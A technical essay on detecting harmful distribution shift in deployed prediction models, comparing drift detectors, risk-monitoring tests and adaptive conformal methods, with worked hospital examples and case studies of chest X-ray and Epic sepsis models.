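A model's decision boundary can also become obsolete without real drift. Suppose the label is positive when two features have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. While the first feature is always negative, a linear model can classify every case correctly by reversing the sign of the second. If the first feature then becomes always positive, that model gets every case wrong, although the rule connecting inputs and labels has not changed. Hinder and colleagues show that flexible models such as decision trees can learn both halves of such a rule at once, while linear models have to discard what they learned from the first half.

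To measure these effects, they ran eight kinds of classifier on eleven datasets, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. Input drift alone significantly lowered accuracy in all but two combinations of classifier and dataset. They created the drift artificially, so the experiment does not show how often input drift lowers accuracy this much in practice.

An operator can rarely check whether the lowest achievable loss has stayed constant, because nobody observes it directly. Even when it has, the theorem shows only whether retraining would help, not whether the harm before or after retraining is acceptable.

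### Fewer errors and three times as many missed patients

Drift, like an update, can reduce the number of errors and still increase the harm. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients a day, of whom 50 are ill. Its model catches 80% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. After real drift, it catches only 40% of the ill patients but wrongly flags only 7% of the healthy ones.

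| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 95 | 66.5 |
| All errors | 105 | 96.5 |
| Harm, if one missed illness equals 50 needless tests | 595 | 1,566.5 |

The error rate falls from 10.5% to 9.65%, so a detector set to catch a rise should not signal. With a reference rate of 10.5% and a tolerance of one point, the CUSUM total now tends to shrink by 0.0185 per case instead of 0.01, which makes an alarm even less likely. DDM would record the lower error rate as its new minimum. ADWIN signals changes in either direction, but at the settings used earlier it would need about 290,000 labelled patients from each side of the change to detect such a small difference. That would take more than nine months, and the signal would indicate an improvement.

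The conclusion would hold with a weight much lower than 50. The drift adds 20 missed illnesses and removes 28.5 needless tests a day, so the harm has grown if a missed illness is worse than about 1.4 needless tests.

*Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (Wang and Abraham, 2015) describes a factory where the share of defective products that a model catches falls from 75% to 25% while its overall error rate stays the same. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) misses this change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) also argues that DDM always misses real drift unless the sum of false positives and false negatives changes.

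Wang and Abraham address this by monitoring four rates: the shares of positive and negative cases that the model gets right, and the shares of its positive and negative predictions that are correct. In the hospital, the share of ill patients the model gets right drops from 80% to 40%. Even a CUSUM would detect this quickly if it tracked only ill patients. The model's error rate among them would jump from 20% to 60%, and at the usual settings the CUSUM would signal after about 128 ill patients, or less than three days' worth.

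Wang and Abraham's claim that their method can detect every variant of concept drift is too strong, because the method uses only the predictions and labels. The four rates, like the overall error rate, are averages over all patients, so an improvement elsewhere can hide a rise in missed illnesses at one clinic.

SHIFT, the procedure that Singh and colleagues propose, tests whether the loss in any sufficiently large subgroup has risen by more than a set tolerance, and whether input drift or real drift is responsible. An expert must choose the tolerance and the minimum subgroup size in advance, and the procedure does not protect groups below that size.

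### What a delay costs

Suppose the hospital does monitor missed illnesses. It learns of them after 30 days, when the patients return with worse symptoms. A cautious detector then needs another 10 days of labels before it signals, and the hospital takes 2 days to withdraw the model and return to its previous screening procedure, which misses 10 patients a day. The number of extra missed patients is

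$$20\times(30+10+2)=840$$

A perfect detector would signal as soon as the first affected labels arrived and would never raise a false alarm. It would remove only the 10-day detection delay, leaving 640 extra missed patients, or 7,340 if the labels took a year to arrive. A perfect detector therefore puts no upper limit on the harm by itself, because the total also depends on how long the labels take, how much harm each day brings and how fast the hospital responds.

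Safety engineers set a similar time limit for machines. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) defines the fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time in which a fault can lead to a failure if no protective mechanism acts. Detection and reaction must both be completed within that interval. If the hospital can tolerate 100 extra missed patients, its interval is five days, so a detector that waits 30 days for labels is too slow.

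The hospital could get faster labels by immediately testing 100 randomly chosen unflagged patients each day. This would find about one illness a day before the drift and about three a day afterwards. A detector that uses only the inputs does not have to wait for labels, but it would work only if the drift affected the inputs. In Singh's simulations, such detectors took about two to eight days on average to signal the shifts in age that they caught. At 20 extra missed patients a day, that delay would mean 40 to 160 more missed patients before anyone responded.

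Late alarms are also a problem in robotics, where the outcome is known within minutes. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements. In more than half of the episodes that allowed a comparison, every real monitor raised its alarm only after recovery was no longer possible. According to the paper, recovery often becomes impossible early, so a late alarm does not prove that the monitor was badly timed.

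*RESCUE* also found that a high detection score can be weak evidence that an alarm is useful. A monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress had an AUC of 0.979 for telling failures from successes. But every failed episode had run until the time limit, so episode length alone identified the failures. Correcting for length lowered the AUC to 0.637.

### The case for early warning

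Researchers built drift detectors to prompt an investigation, not to certify safety, so defenders of drift detection can reply that they never made the claim being criticized. Podkopaev and Ramdas present their test as a way to decide when to consider retraining or re-evaluating a model, and Singh and colleagues say that a positive result from their test warrants further investigation. Even Gower-Winter and colleagues, who call drift detection ill-posed, do not think it is pointless.

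The reply is right that early warning can prevent a great deal of harm. If the hospital had no detector and found the fault in an audit a year after it began, it would miss 7,300 extra patients instead of 840. An experiment in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) shows a similar benefit for a robot arm. The researchers introduced faults into 180 runs, and the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of them. When an alarm automatically stopped the arm, it left the workspace in only 19. There were no alarms in the runs without faults.

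Unlike the hospital's diagnostic model, the robot stops automatically, and its arm is safe once stopped, though it does not finish its task. If the hospital switches off the model, it needs another way to find patients who are ill.

Even if detection reduces expected harm, it does not guarantee that harm stays below a limit. The stop prevented most of the robot's departures from the workspace, but 19 in 180 may still be too many. Expected harm also falls only if people respond to alarms and keep up their other checks. If the hospital cancelled its annual audit because it had a detector for the overall error rate, the drift in the example could continue for years, and patients would be less safe than without the detector.

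### What would complete the argument

To argue that the system is safe, the hospital needs a measure of harm that gives missed illnesses their proper weight, and evidence that the harm was acceptable at release. It has to apply the measure to every group it has promised to protect, and review the measure whenever staff begin using the predictions for a new purpose.

It then needs a limit on the harm that can build up before a fault is corrected. If a fault adds at most r units of harm a day, and D stands for the longest time that each stage can take,

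$$\text{extra harm per fault}\le r\,(D_{\text{labels}}+D_{\text{detection}}+D_{\text{response}})$$

In the example, r cannot exceed 40 more missed patients a day, because only 50 are ill and the hospital already misses 10. The limit over 42 days is therefore 1,680. If the hospital used the model for only a tenth of its patients, the limit would fall to 168. The detection time is the hardest part to guarantee because a detector can miss a change by chance, so the hospital can state a limit only with the probability of exceeding it.

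Because response time is limited, operators need a plan. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), they should specify, for each condition they monitor, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. Solozobov notes that even recent detectors designed to separate harmful shifts from benign ones do not connect their output to such a plan.

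Finally, the hospital needs a safe fallback. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that a single failure can disable both a system and its fallback if they share a sensor or a model. If the drift began when the laboratory replaced a blood analyzer, for instance, the old screening procedure may rely on the same altered readings. The hospital would then have to test the procedure on current patients before assuming that it would miss only 10 a day.

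## Tests that track harm instead of drift

An operator can test directly whether harm has passed a limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test to raise an alarm only if the model's risk has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The test works with any loss that has fixed upper and lower limits, so the hospital in the previous example could count a missed illness as 1 and a needless follow-up test as 0.02. On this scale, the drift in that example raises the average harm per patient from 0.012 to 0.031, even though the error rate falls.

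### Two bounds and an alarm

Let R₀ be the model's risk under the original conditions and Rᵢ its risk on the i-th case in use. The running risk is the average of the Rᵢ since monitoring began. The null hypothesis, which an alarm rejects, is that the running risk has never exceeded the original risk by more than a tolerance ε:

$$H_0:\quad \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}R_i\le R_0+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } t\ge 1$$

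Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the test works with bounds:

1. Before release, the operator measures the loss on a labelled sample and computes an upper bound U. The original risk lies below U with probability at least 1 − δ₀.
2. After each new label, the operator computes a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk. With probability at least 1 − δ₁, every one of these bounds is correct, however many there are.
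3. The test raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

When the null hypothesis is true, an alarm can occur only if one of the two bounds is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ₀ + δ₁, or 5% if each is 2.5%, however long the run lasts.

An ordinary confidence bound is unsuitable for the second step because it is valid only for a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed a standard 90% bound as cases arrived in a simulated stream whose true mean never changed, and the chance that the bound had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. A Bonferroni correction can spread the 10% error allowance over an endless series of checks, but one common schedule leaves only 0.0006% for the hundredth check, which makes the bound very cautious. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use confidence sequences, which are bounds built to hold at all times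 simultaneously.

The guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent cases, but the data can change in any way. Late labels delay the alarm but don't invalidate it. The labelled cases must represent the cases that matter, so a bank that sees outcomes only for approved loans can test the risk only for those loans.

The two safety margins create a range of harmful shifts that the test will probably never detect. Suppose a model had a 10% error rate on 1,000 cases before release, the upper bound adds 2.5 percentage points, and the tolerance is 5 points, so the alarm threshold is 17.5%. A rise to 17% exceeds the tolerance, but the probability of an alarm stays below δ₁ no matter how many labels arrive. A larger sample before release narrows this range.

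### How the test performed

In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used two overlapping classes and changed their shares, with a tolerance of 5 points. Bounds that accounted for how much the losses varied detected harmful shifts more often, and from fewer cases, than bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality. In a second simulation, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85%, by 10 points every 200 cases. The set-up implies that the error rate rose from about 13% to 29%, and the test consistently detected the increase.

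The experiments also covered image classifiers given distorted pictures. For handwritten digits, the tolerance was 10 points and the test ran 50 times for each distortion. Moving the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, although a person would barely notice the difference, while motion blur and added zigzag lines were not. For small color photographs, the monitored model returned a set of possible labels, designed to contain the right one 90% of the time. Of three strengths of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently triggered an alarm at a tolerance of 5 points. The experiments support the claim that the test can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones when every case has a label and the shifts are large and persistent.

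### A few true labels and many model-made ones

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* extends the test to streams where labels are scarce. The method, PPRM, uses a second model g to label the cases that no person has labelled, then uses the few true labels to correct g's mistakes. At each step the operator has n labelled cases and N unlabelled ones, marked here with a tilde, and estimates the current risk of the deployed model f as

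$$\hat R_t=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}L\big(f(\tilde x_j),g(\tilde x_j)\big)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)-\eta\,L\big(f(x_i),g(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the model-made labels. Suppose η is 1 and g disagrees with the deployed model on 12% of the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, g disagrees with the deployed model 10% of the time, but the deployed model's true error rate is 15%. The model-made labels understate the error rate there by 5 points, so the correction adds 5 points to the 12%, giving an estimate of 17%.

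The estimate equals the true risk on average, however bad g is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution and the operator chooses η using only earlier data. PPRM then averages the estimates over time and computes the same kind of bounds as Podkopaev and Ramdas, so it has the same false-alarm guarantee.

If the world changes and g begins to mislabel cases, the correction also uses true labels from the same period to estimate and remove g's new bias. The estimate becomes noisier, so alarms come later, but the probability of a false alarm stays within the guaranteed limit. This protection is weaker when labels arrive late, because an operator who corrects today's unlabelled cases with last month's labels assumes that g's bias has not changed since. Real drift can break that assumption.

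In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The photographs in the image task became noisier over time. The other task gave a small language model questions that it was less and less able to answer. The table shows, in time steps, when the running risk passed the tolerance and when each method raised its alarm.

| Task | Risk passes the tolerance | PPRM alarm | Alarm with true labels only |
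|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| Question answering | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

PPRM shortened the delay by 20% on the photographs and 12% on the questions. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm on the photographs during the experiment. These results are for a generous false-alarm allowance of 25% over the run, and a stricter one would lengthen every delay.

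A better labelling model g helps PPRM raise the alarm sooner. On the question task, when the program adjusted η as it ran, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest. A poor labelling model can make PPRM slower than using the true labels alone, because each estimate can fall anywhere between −η and 1 + η instead of between 0 and 1, which requires a wider safety margin. PPRM is faster only if g's labels reduce the noise enough to make up for that wider margin.

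### Predicted errors in place of labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to detect harmful shift without any labels from deployment. They train a second model, an error estimator r(x), to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the inputs. They argue that this can be easier than the original task, because the estimator only has to recognize the kinds of case the model handles badly.

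The estimates are too inaccurate to average directly, so the researchers use them only to separate high errors from low ones. On labelled data, they search for two thresholds, q for the true error E and another, q̂, for the estimated error. A case with r(x) above q̂ receives a flag. Among threshold pairs for which at most 20% of flags are wrong, they choose the pair that catches the most true high errors. In use, the better of their two tests raises an alarm when

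$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}[r(x_k)>\hat q]-\hat P_0(r>\hat q,\,E\le q)-w_t-w_n>\hat P_0(r>\hat q,\,E>q)+w_n+\varepsilon$$

The first term is the share of cases flagged so far. The first P̂₀ term is the share of cases wrongly flagged in the labelled data from before release, and the second is the share correctly flagged. The w terms are safety margins. The false-alarm guarantee assumes only that the share of cases wrongly flagged is no larger in use than it was before release.

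The researchers tested this on artificial shifts in four datasets and on natural differences between states and years in US census data, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared it with a simpler method that averages the estimated errors.

| Data | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four datasets, artificial shifts | flags | 83% | 11% |
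| Four datasets, artificial shifts | average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
| Census, natural shifts | flags | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census, natural shifts | average estimated error | 1% | 19% |

Flags clearly work better than averages, even though the estimators behind them were weak and explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the errors on the four datasets. But on the census data, the more realistic test, the method missed over half of the harmful shifts. The harmful shifts included very small ones, because the researchers counted any increase in error as harmful. Their assumption held in only about half of the cases they checked, but where it failed, the excess of wrong flags was usually below one percentage point.

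The two P̂₀ terms in the formula add up to the share of cases flagged before release, so apart from the margins, the test only checks whether flags have become more common. This makes it a test for input drift, aimed at the kinds of input that used to cause errors. If real drift triples the number of high errors without changing the inputs, the error estimator is out of date, but the share of flags stays the same and the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than before. The guarantee still holds because it covers only false alarms.

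The opposite failure is a false alarm. If new customers resemble a difficult group but the model handles them well, the share of flagged cases might double while the share of high errors does not change. Amoukou and colleagues expect large violations of this kind to be rare, because the shift would have to increase the share of cases with a high estimated error and a low true one. An operator can check for this only by labelling some of the flagged cases. Labelling some unflagged cases as well would show whether the estimator has begun to miss errors.

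Nguyen and colleagues test for shifts in pretrained tabular models' inputs by briefly retraining the model's final stage to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set from the original conditions. On familiar data these two aims conflict, so the loss on the labelled set stays high. If the loss is unusually low, the new batch probably differs from the original data. With K trial runs on familiar data, the probability of a false alarm on one batch is at most α + 1/(K+1), or 6% for α = 5% and K = 99. This limit applies only when the inputs have not changed, so it does not cover alarms on harmless shifts. The researchers' proof that a shift lowers the loss covers only severe shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets for which they estimated it.

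### What a false-alarm guarantee leaves open

These guarantees limit false alarms, but they don't limit how much harm a monitor misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero and misses all harm. Limiting missed harm would require further assumptions about the size of the rise in harm, how long it lasts and how many labels arrive.

The running risk adds a problem of its own, because it dilutes recent damage with a good past. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% for 100 days and then 3%, and the limit is 1.5%. The average after d bad days exceeds the limit when

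$$\frac{100\times 1\%+d\times 3\%}{100+d}>1.5\%$$

which takes 34 days. For all of that time, the current error rate is twice the limit. After 1,000 good days it would take 334. If the bad period lasts only 30 days, the average peaks at 1.46%, so the null hypothesis is never false and any alarm would count as a mistake. The calculation also leaves out the safety margins, which make a real alarm later still.

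The same thing happens in the simulation with rising class shares. The set-up implies that the current error rate passed the tolerance at about case 400, but the running average did not pass it until about case 945.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the average. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss of each case, given everything that came before, is at most a fixed limit τ. The test works like a series of bets against this hypothesis. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1, and each loss zᵢ multiplies it:

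$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\tau)\big)$$

The gambler chooses each bet λᵢ using only earlier cases. If the risk is within the limit, the game is fair or unfavorable to the gambler, so the chance that a starting stake of 1 ever grows to 1/δ is at most δ. The test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5%.

For the hospital, with a limit of 0.02 and a constant bet of 0.62, each missed illness multiplies the stake by 1.61, each correct prediction reduces it by 1.2%, and each needless test leaves it unchanged. If the statistical test begins on the day of the drift, the stake reaches 20 after about 1,000 labelled patients, which takes one day.

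But a long calm period can also delay this test. With the same constant bet, ten good days would shrink the stake so much that it would take nearly 23 bad days to reach 20. A gambler who stops betting while recent losses are low avoids much of this, but must notice the change before betting again.

A surer remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them does. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this conversion, which goes back to a 1971 result by Lorden. The newest tests don't include data from the calm period, as the older ones do. The operator gives up the guarantee for the whole run and gets a weaker one, an average of at least 1/δ cases between false alarms. At 1,000 patients a day, the hospital has to set δ to 1 in 365,000 to make that interval a year. Detection then takes a little over four days of labels instead of one, which is still far quicker than waiting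 for an average to move.

An operator can also require evidence that the model is safe. The tests so far treat the model as acceptable until the data show otherwise, so they give the same result when labels are lacking as when the model is safe. Timans and colleagues describe a reversed test for stable data, which starts from the hypothesis that the risk is too high and gathers evidence against it. At the hospital's original level of harm, this test would need about 1,360 labelled patients to reject that hypothesis at the 5% level. The result supports a claim of safety only as long as the data don't drift.

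Timans and colleagues run their test in parallel for many decision thresholds, such as the risk score above which a hospital treats a patient. The false-alarm guarantee covers each threshold separately, so it doesn't hold for an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold still looks acceptable. The researchers leave how to adapt a model safely to future work.

The overall risk, like the overall error rate, can stay within its limit while a small group fares much worse. The null hypothesis is then still true, so the test's false-alarm guarantee keeps alarms rare. Testing each group separately avoids this, but keeping the total false-alarm probability at 5% across ten groups leaves 0.5% for each test. A betting test then needs about 77% more cases from the affected group than it would at 5%.

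### Prediction sets that adjust themselves

A system can report more uncertainty when its predictions get worse, instead of raising an alarm. A conformal prediction set is a range of outcomes built from a model's past errors. If 90% of past forecasts were within 8 units of the truth, the set is the forecast plus or minus 8. Such a set misses the true outcome about 10% of the time while the data are stable, but it may miss far more often after drift.

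Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the width after every case. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the setting in use, so that the set at time t covers a share 1 − αₜ of past errors. With errₜ equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and each hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next set. These changes balance when one case in ten is a miss.

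They prove that for any data whatsoever,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

The proof relies on the setting always staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If the setting falls below 0, the set includes every outcome, so no miss can occur and the setting rises. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the setting falls. The setting moves by γ for every miss above or below the target number, so the total surplus or shortfall of misses cannot grow without limit.

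With α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. After 1,000 cases the bound is 18.1 percentage points, which allows any miss rate up to 28.1%. After 100,000 cases it is 0.18 points, which allows miss rates from 9.82% to 10.18%.

The published bound is looser than necessary in the dangerous direction, where misses exceed their target number. The setting starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.005, so there can be at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 excess misses. The miss rate is therefore at most 12.1% after 1,000 cases and 10.02% after 100,000. These limits apply only when counting from the first case. Over a later stretch that begins with a high setting, the excess can reach 202 misses.

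Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices. They examined 12 stocks and presented results for four on which a fixed setting clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. With the adaptive setting, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each prediction independently had a 10% chance of missing. They found the same for county results of the 2020 American election, sorted by time zone to imitate the order of counting. But when they used a less suitable measure of share-price error that wasn't scaled to the expected volatility, coverage swung much more widely around 90%. The long-run bound held in both versions.

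### When the misses come together

Misses can cluster even when their average rate is correct. Suppose forecasts become unusually accurate for 1,800 cases in a row, so that every set contains the outcome. The setting climbs from 0.1 to 1, and the sets shrink to almost nothing. If conditions then worsen, the next 200 sets may all miss before the setting returns to 0.1. The miss rate over the 2,000 cases is then exactly the target 10%, even though all 200 misses were consecutive.

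The average miss rate can also be right when the sets are useless. A system with no model can miss exactly 10% of cases by returning every possible outcome nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains why the long-run guarantee is so easy to meet. The guarantee depends only on how αₜ is updated, so researchers can change how they build the sets without affecting it. The paper changes them by also correcting past errors in light of new data, in order to adapt faster. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) describes the trade-off as replacing a guarantee for each case with one for the average.

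Gibbs and Candès also derived a bound for a single moment, under strong assumptions. With α\* for the setting that would be exactly right at a given time, and under ideal calibration, the average squared gap between the true miss probability and the target is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big|\alpha^*_{t+1}-\alpha^*_t\big|+\frac{\gamma}{2}$$

Without drift, a step size of 0.005 allows a typical gap of up to 5 points around the 10% target. If the right setting moves by an average of only 0.0001 per case, the typical gap can be as large as 15 points. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that this result rests on three unrealistic assumptions, namely that the amount of drift is known, the data come from a hidden Markov model and nobody refits the prediction model. The paper's own method needs none of these assumptions and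 adjusts to the speed of drift. Its bound on coverage over short periods still depends on how much the right setting moves, and it becomes a bound for single moments only if the distribution is smooth enough.

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) points out that even stable data do not guarantee a correct miss probability at each moment. Versions whose step size shrinks over time solve this for stable data and keep the long-run average miss rate for all other data, but they respond slowly to drift once the step is small.

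*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) gives a much stronger local guarantee. For a target of 10% and a fixed learning rate, at least nine hits follow every miss, so no ten consecutive cases contain more than one miss. This rules out the run of 200. But for the guarantee to hold for any sequence of outcomes, the nine sets after a miss must include every possible outcome. A doctor would then receive the answer "ill or healthy" nine times, which can't be wrong but doesn't help with any of the nine decisions.

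All of these methods update on each outcome before the next prediction, and Gibbs and Candès list late outcomes as an open problem. If outcomes arrive 1,000 cases late, the first correction after a sudden change is delayed by 1,000 cases. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to delayed outcomes. The average still approaches the target, but the bound at any single moment depends on how much the data shift during the whole delay.

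Other researchers have strengthened the guarantee across cases instead of across time. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes several versions. Group-conditional coverage requires the right miss rate within each listed group, such as each clinic. Threshold-calibrated coverage requires it among all cases with the same width setting, which rules out meeting the target rate with nine full sets and one empty one. Multivalid coverage combines the two requirements.

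Group coverage is still an average over time, and small groups take longest to benefit from it. If a hospital runs a separate update for each group, the bound of 181/T still applies, but T counts only that group's cases. If a group makes up one patient in a thousand, the hospital must see about a million patients before that group's bound falls to 18.1 percentage points.

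## Evidence from medical, credit and language-model systems in use

Hospitals, banks and software firms have run prediction models for years but have published little about what their monitoring found. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study of a monitoring service for medical AI, mentions only a few recent reports on monitoring in live use. Much of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who replayed stored records as if the model were running live.

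Nobody has a reliable figure for how often deployed models get worse. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in tissue diagnosis, cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets deteriorated. The review warns that this does not estimate the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate, because the combinations came from many fields. Participants in an interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, commonly reported deterioration, but their accounts do not establish how often it occurs.

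### Chest X-rays in the first wave of COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared input drift with model performance on 239,235 chest X-rays taken by a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, between 2016 and 2020. The model checked each image for 14 findings, such as pneumonia and lung opacity. The drift detector compressed each image to 512 numbers and combined these with the model's outputs. It then used a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to compare 500 images from one period, usually 30 days, with 500 from an earlier period.

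When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, radiologists could see that cloudy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, had become frequent and that fewer patients were coming in with other illnesses. The detector signalled the start and end of the first wave, with a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over the findings, stayed about the same.

An operator who treated the alarm as proof of worse predictions would therefore have been wrong by this measure. But a stable AUC is also weak evidence that patients were safe. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it does not measure how many ill patients fall below the threshold in use. COVID-19 was also not one of the 14 findings, so the model could correctly report a lung opacity without helping anyone recognize the new disease.

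Averaging scores across findings hides changes in individual ones. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more. The labels are also a weak point, because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports. If a change in patients also changes how radiologists write, the software may make different mistakes, which would make the measured performance unreliable.

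The detector's sensitivity depended heavily on who the new patients were. In tests comparing two samples of 4,000 images each, the researchers replaced part of the newer sample with patients from a single group. Replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but with patients aged 65 and over it took 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. A hospital that relies on this detector would notice an influx of young adults much sooner than an influx of old people, who may be at greater risk.

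Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected an increase in male patients once they replaced 40% of the sample. With 500, it did not detect even the largest increase. The pandemic comparison used only 500 images, so COVID-19 must have changed the X-rays far more than these shifts in patient mix did. A large radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months.

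Kore and colleagues recommend drift detection as a trigger for re-evaluating a model, and they give an example of why labels alone may not be enough. In the example, a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month, because that was once the mix of its patients. It finds 7 wrong alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If the mix reverses to 10 men and 90 women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the monthly check still gives 9%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which do not follow from its counts.) A detector on the inputs would show that the sample no longer represents the patients. A fresh random sample each month would correct the error directly.

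Random checks become more important when a model works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that report healthy-looking X-rays without a radiologist. The usual audits compare a radiologist's report with another reading, so they can't be done when no radiologist writes a report. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the images the system classified as normal. According to the article, reports of adverse events will probably be insufficient, because hospitals report few problems with medical devices.

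### A sepsis model that was poor from the first day

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that warns hospitals which patients are likely to develop it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

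In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, based on about 38,500 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations, and about one alert in eight was correct.

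A drift detector would have used the model's poor performance as its reference, as with the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. A developer's figures may not hold at the hospital where the model is used, so evidence that the starting level of harm is acceptable has to come from that hospital.

Drift between 2015 and 2018 may explain part of the gap, but there are other explanations. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted Epic's analysis but said that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had used only billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The patient populations also differed, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison in which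 the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Part of the model's apparent accuracy also came from doctors' judgment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when tested only on data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection, so a model that learns from such orders partly repeats the doctor's judgment. The model could become less accurate when doctors change their ordering habits, even if the patients stay the same.

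In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The health systems also kept computing the old model's scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

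The four systems still differed a great deal. At each site, the researchers looked for the score at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Share of alerted encounters with sepsis | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
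| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, even though the model and its inputs had not changed. Michigan could not detect this mistake from the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

The 60% figure leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. The excluded patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

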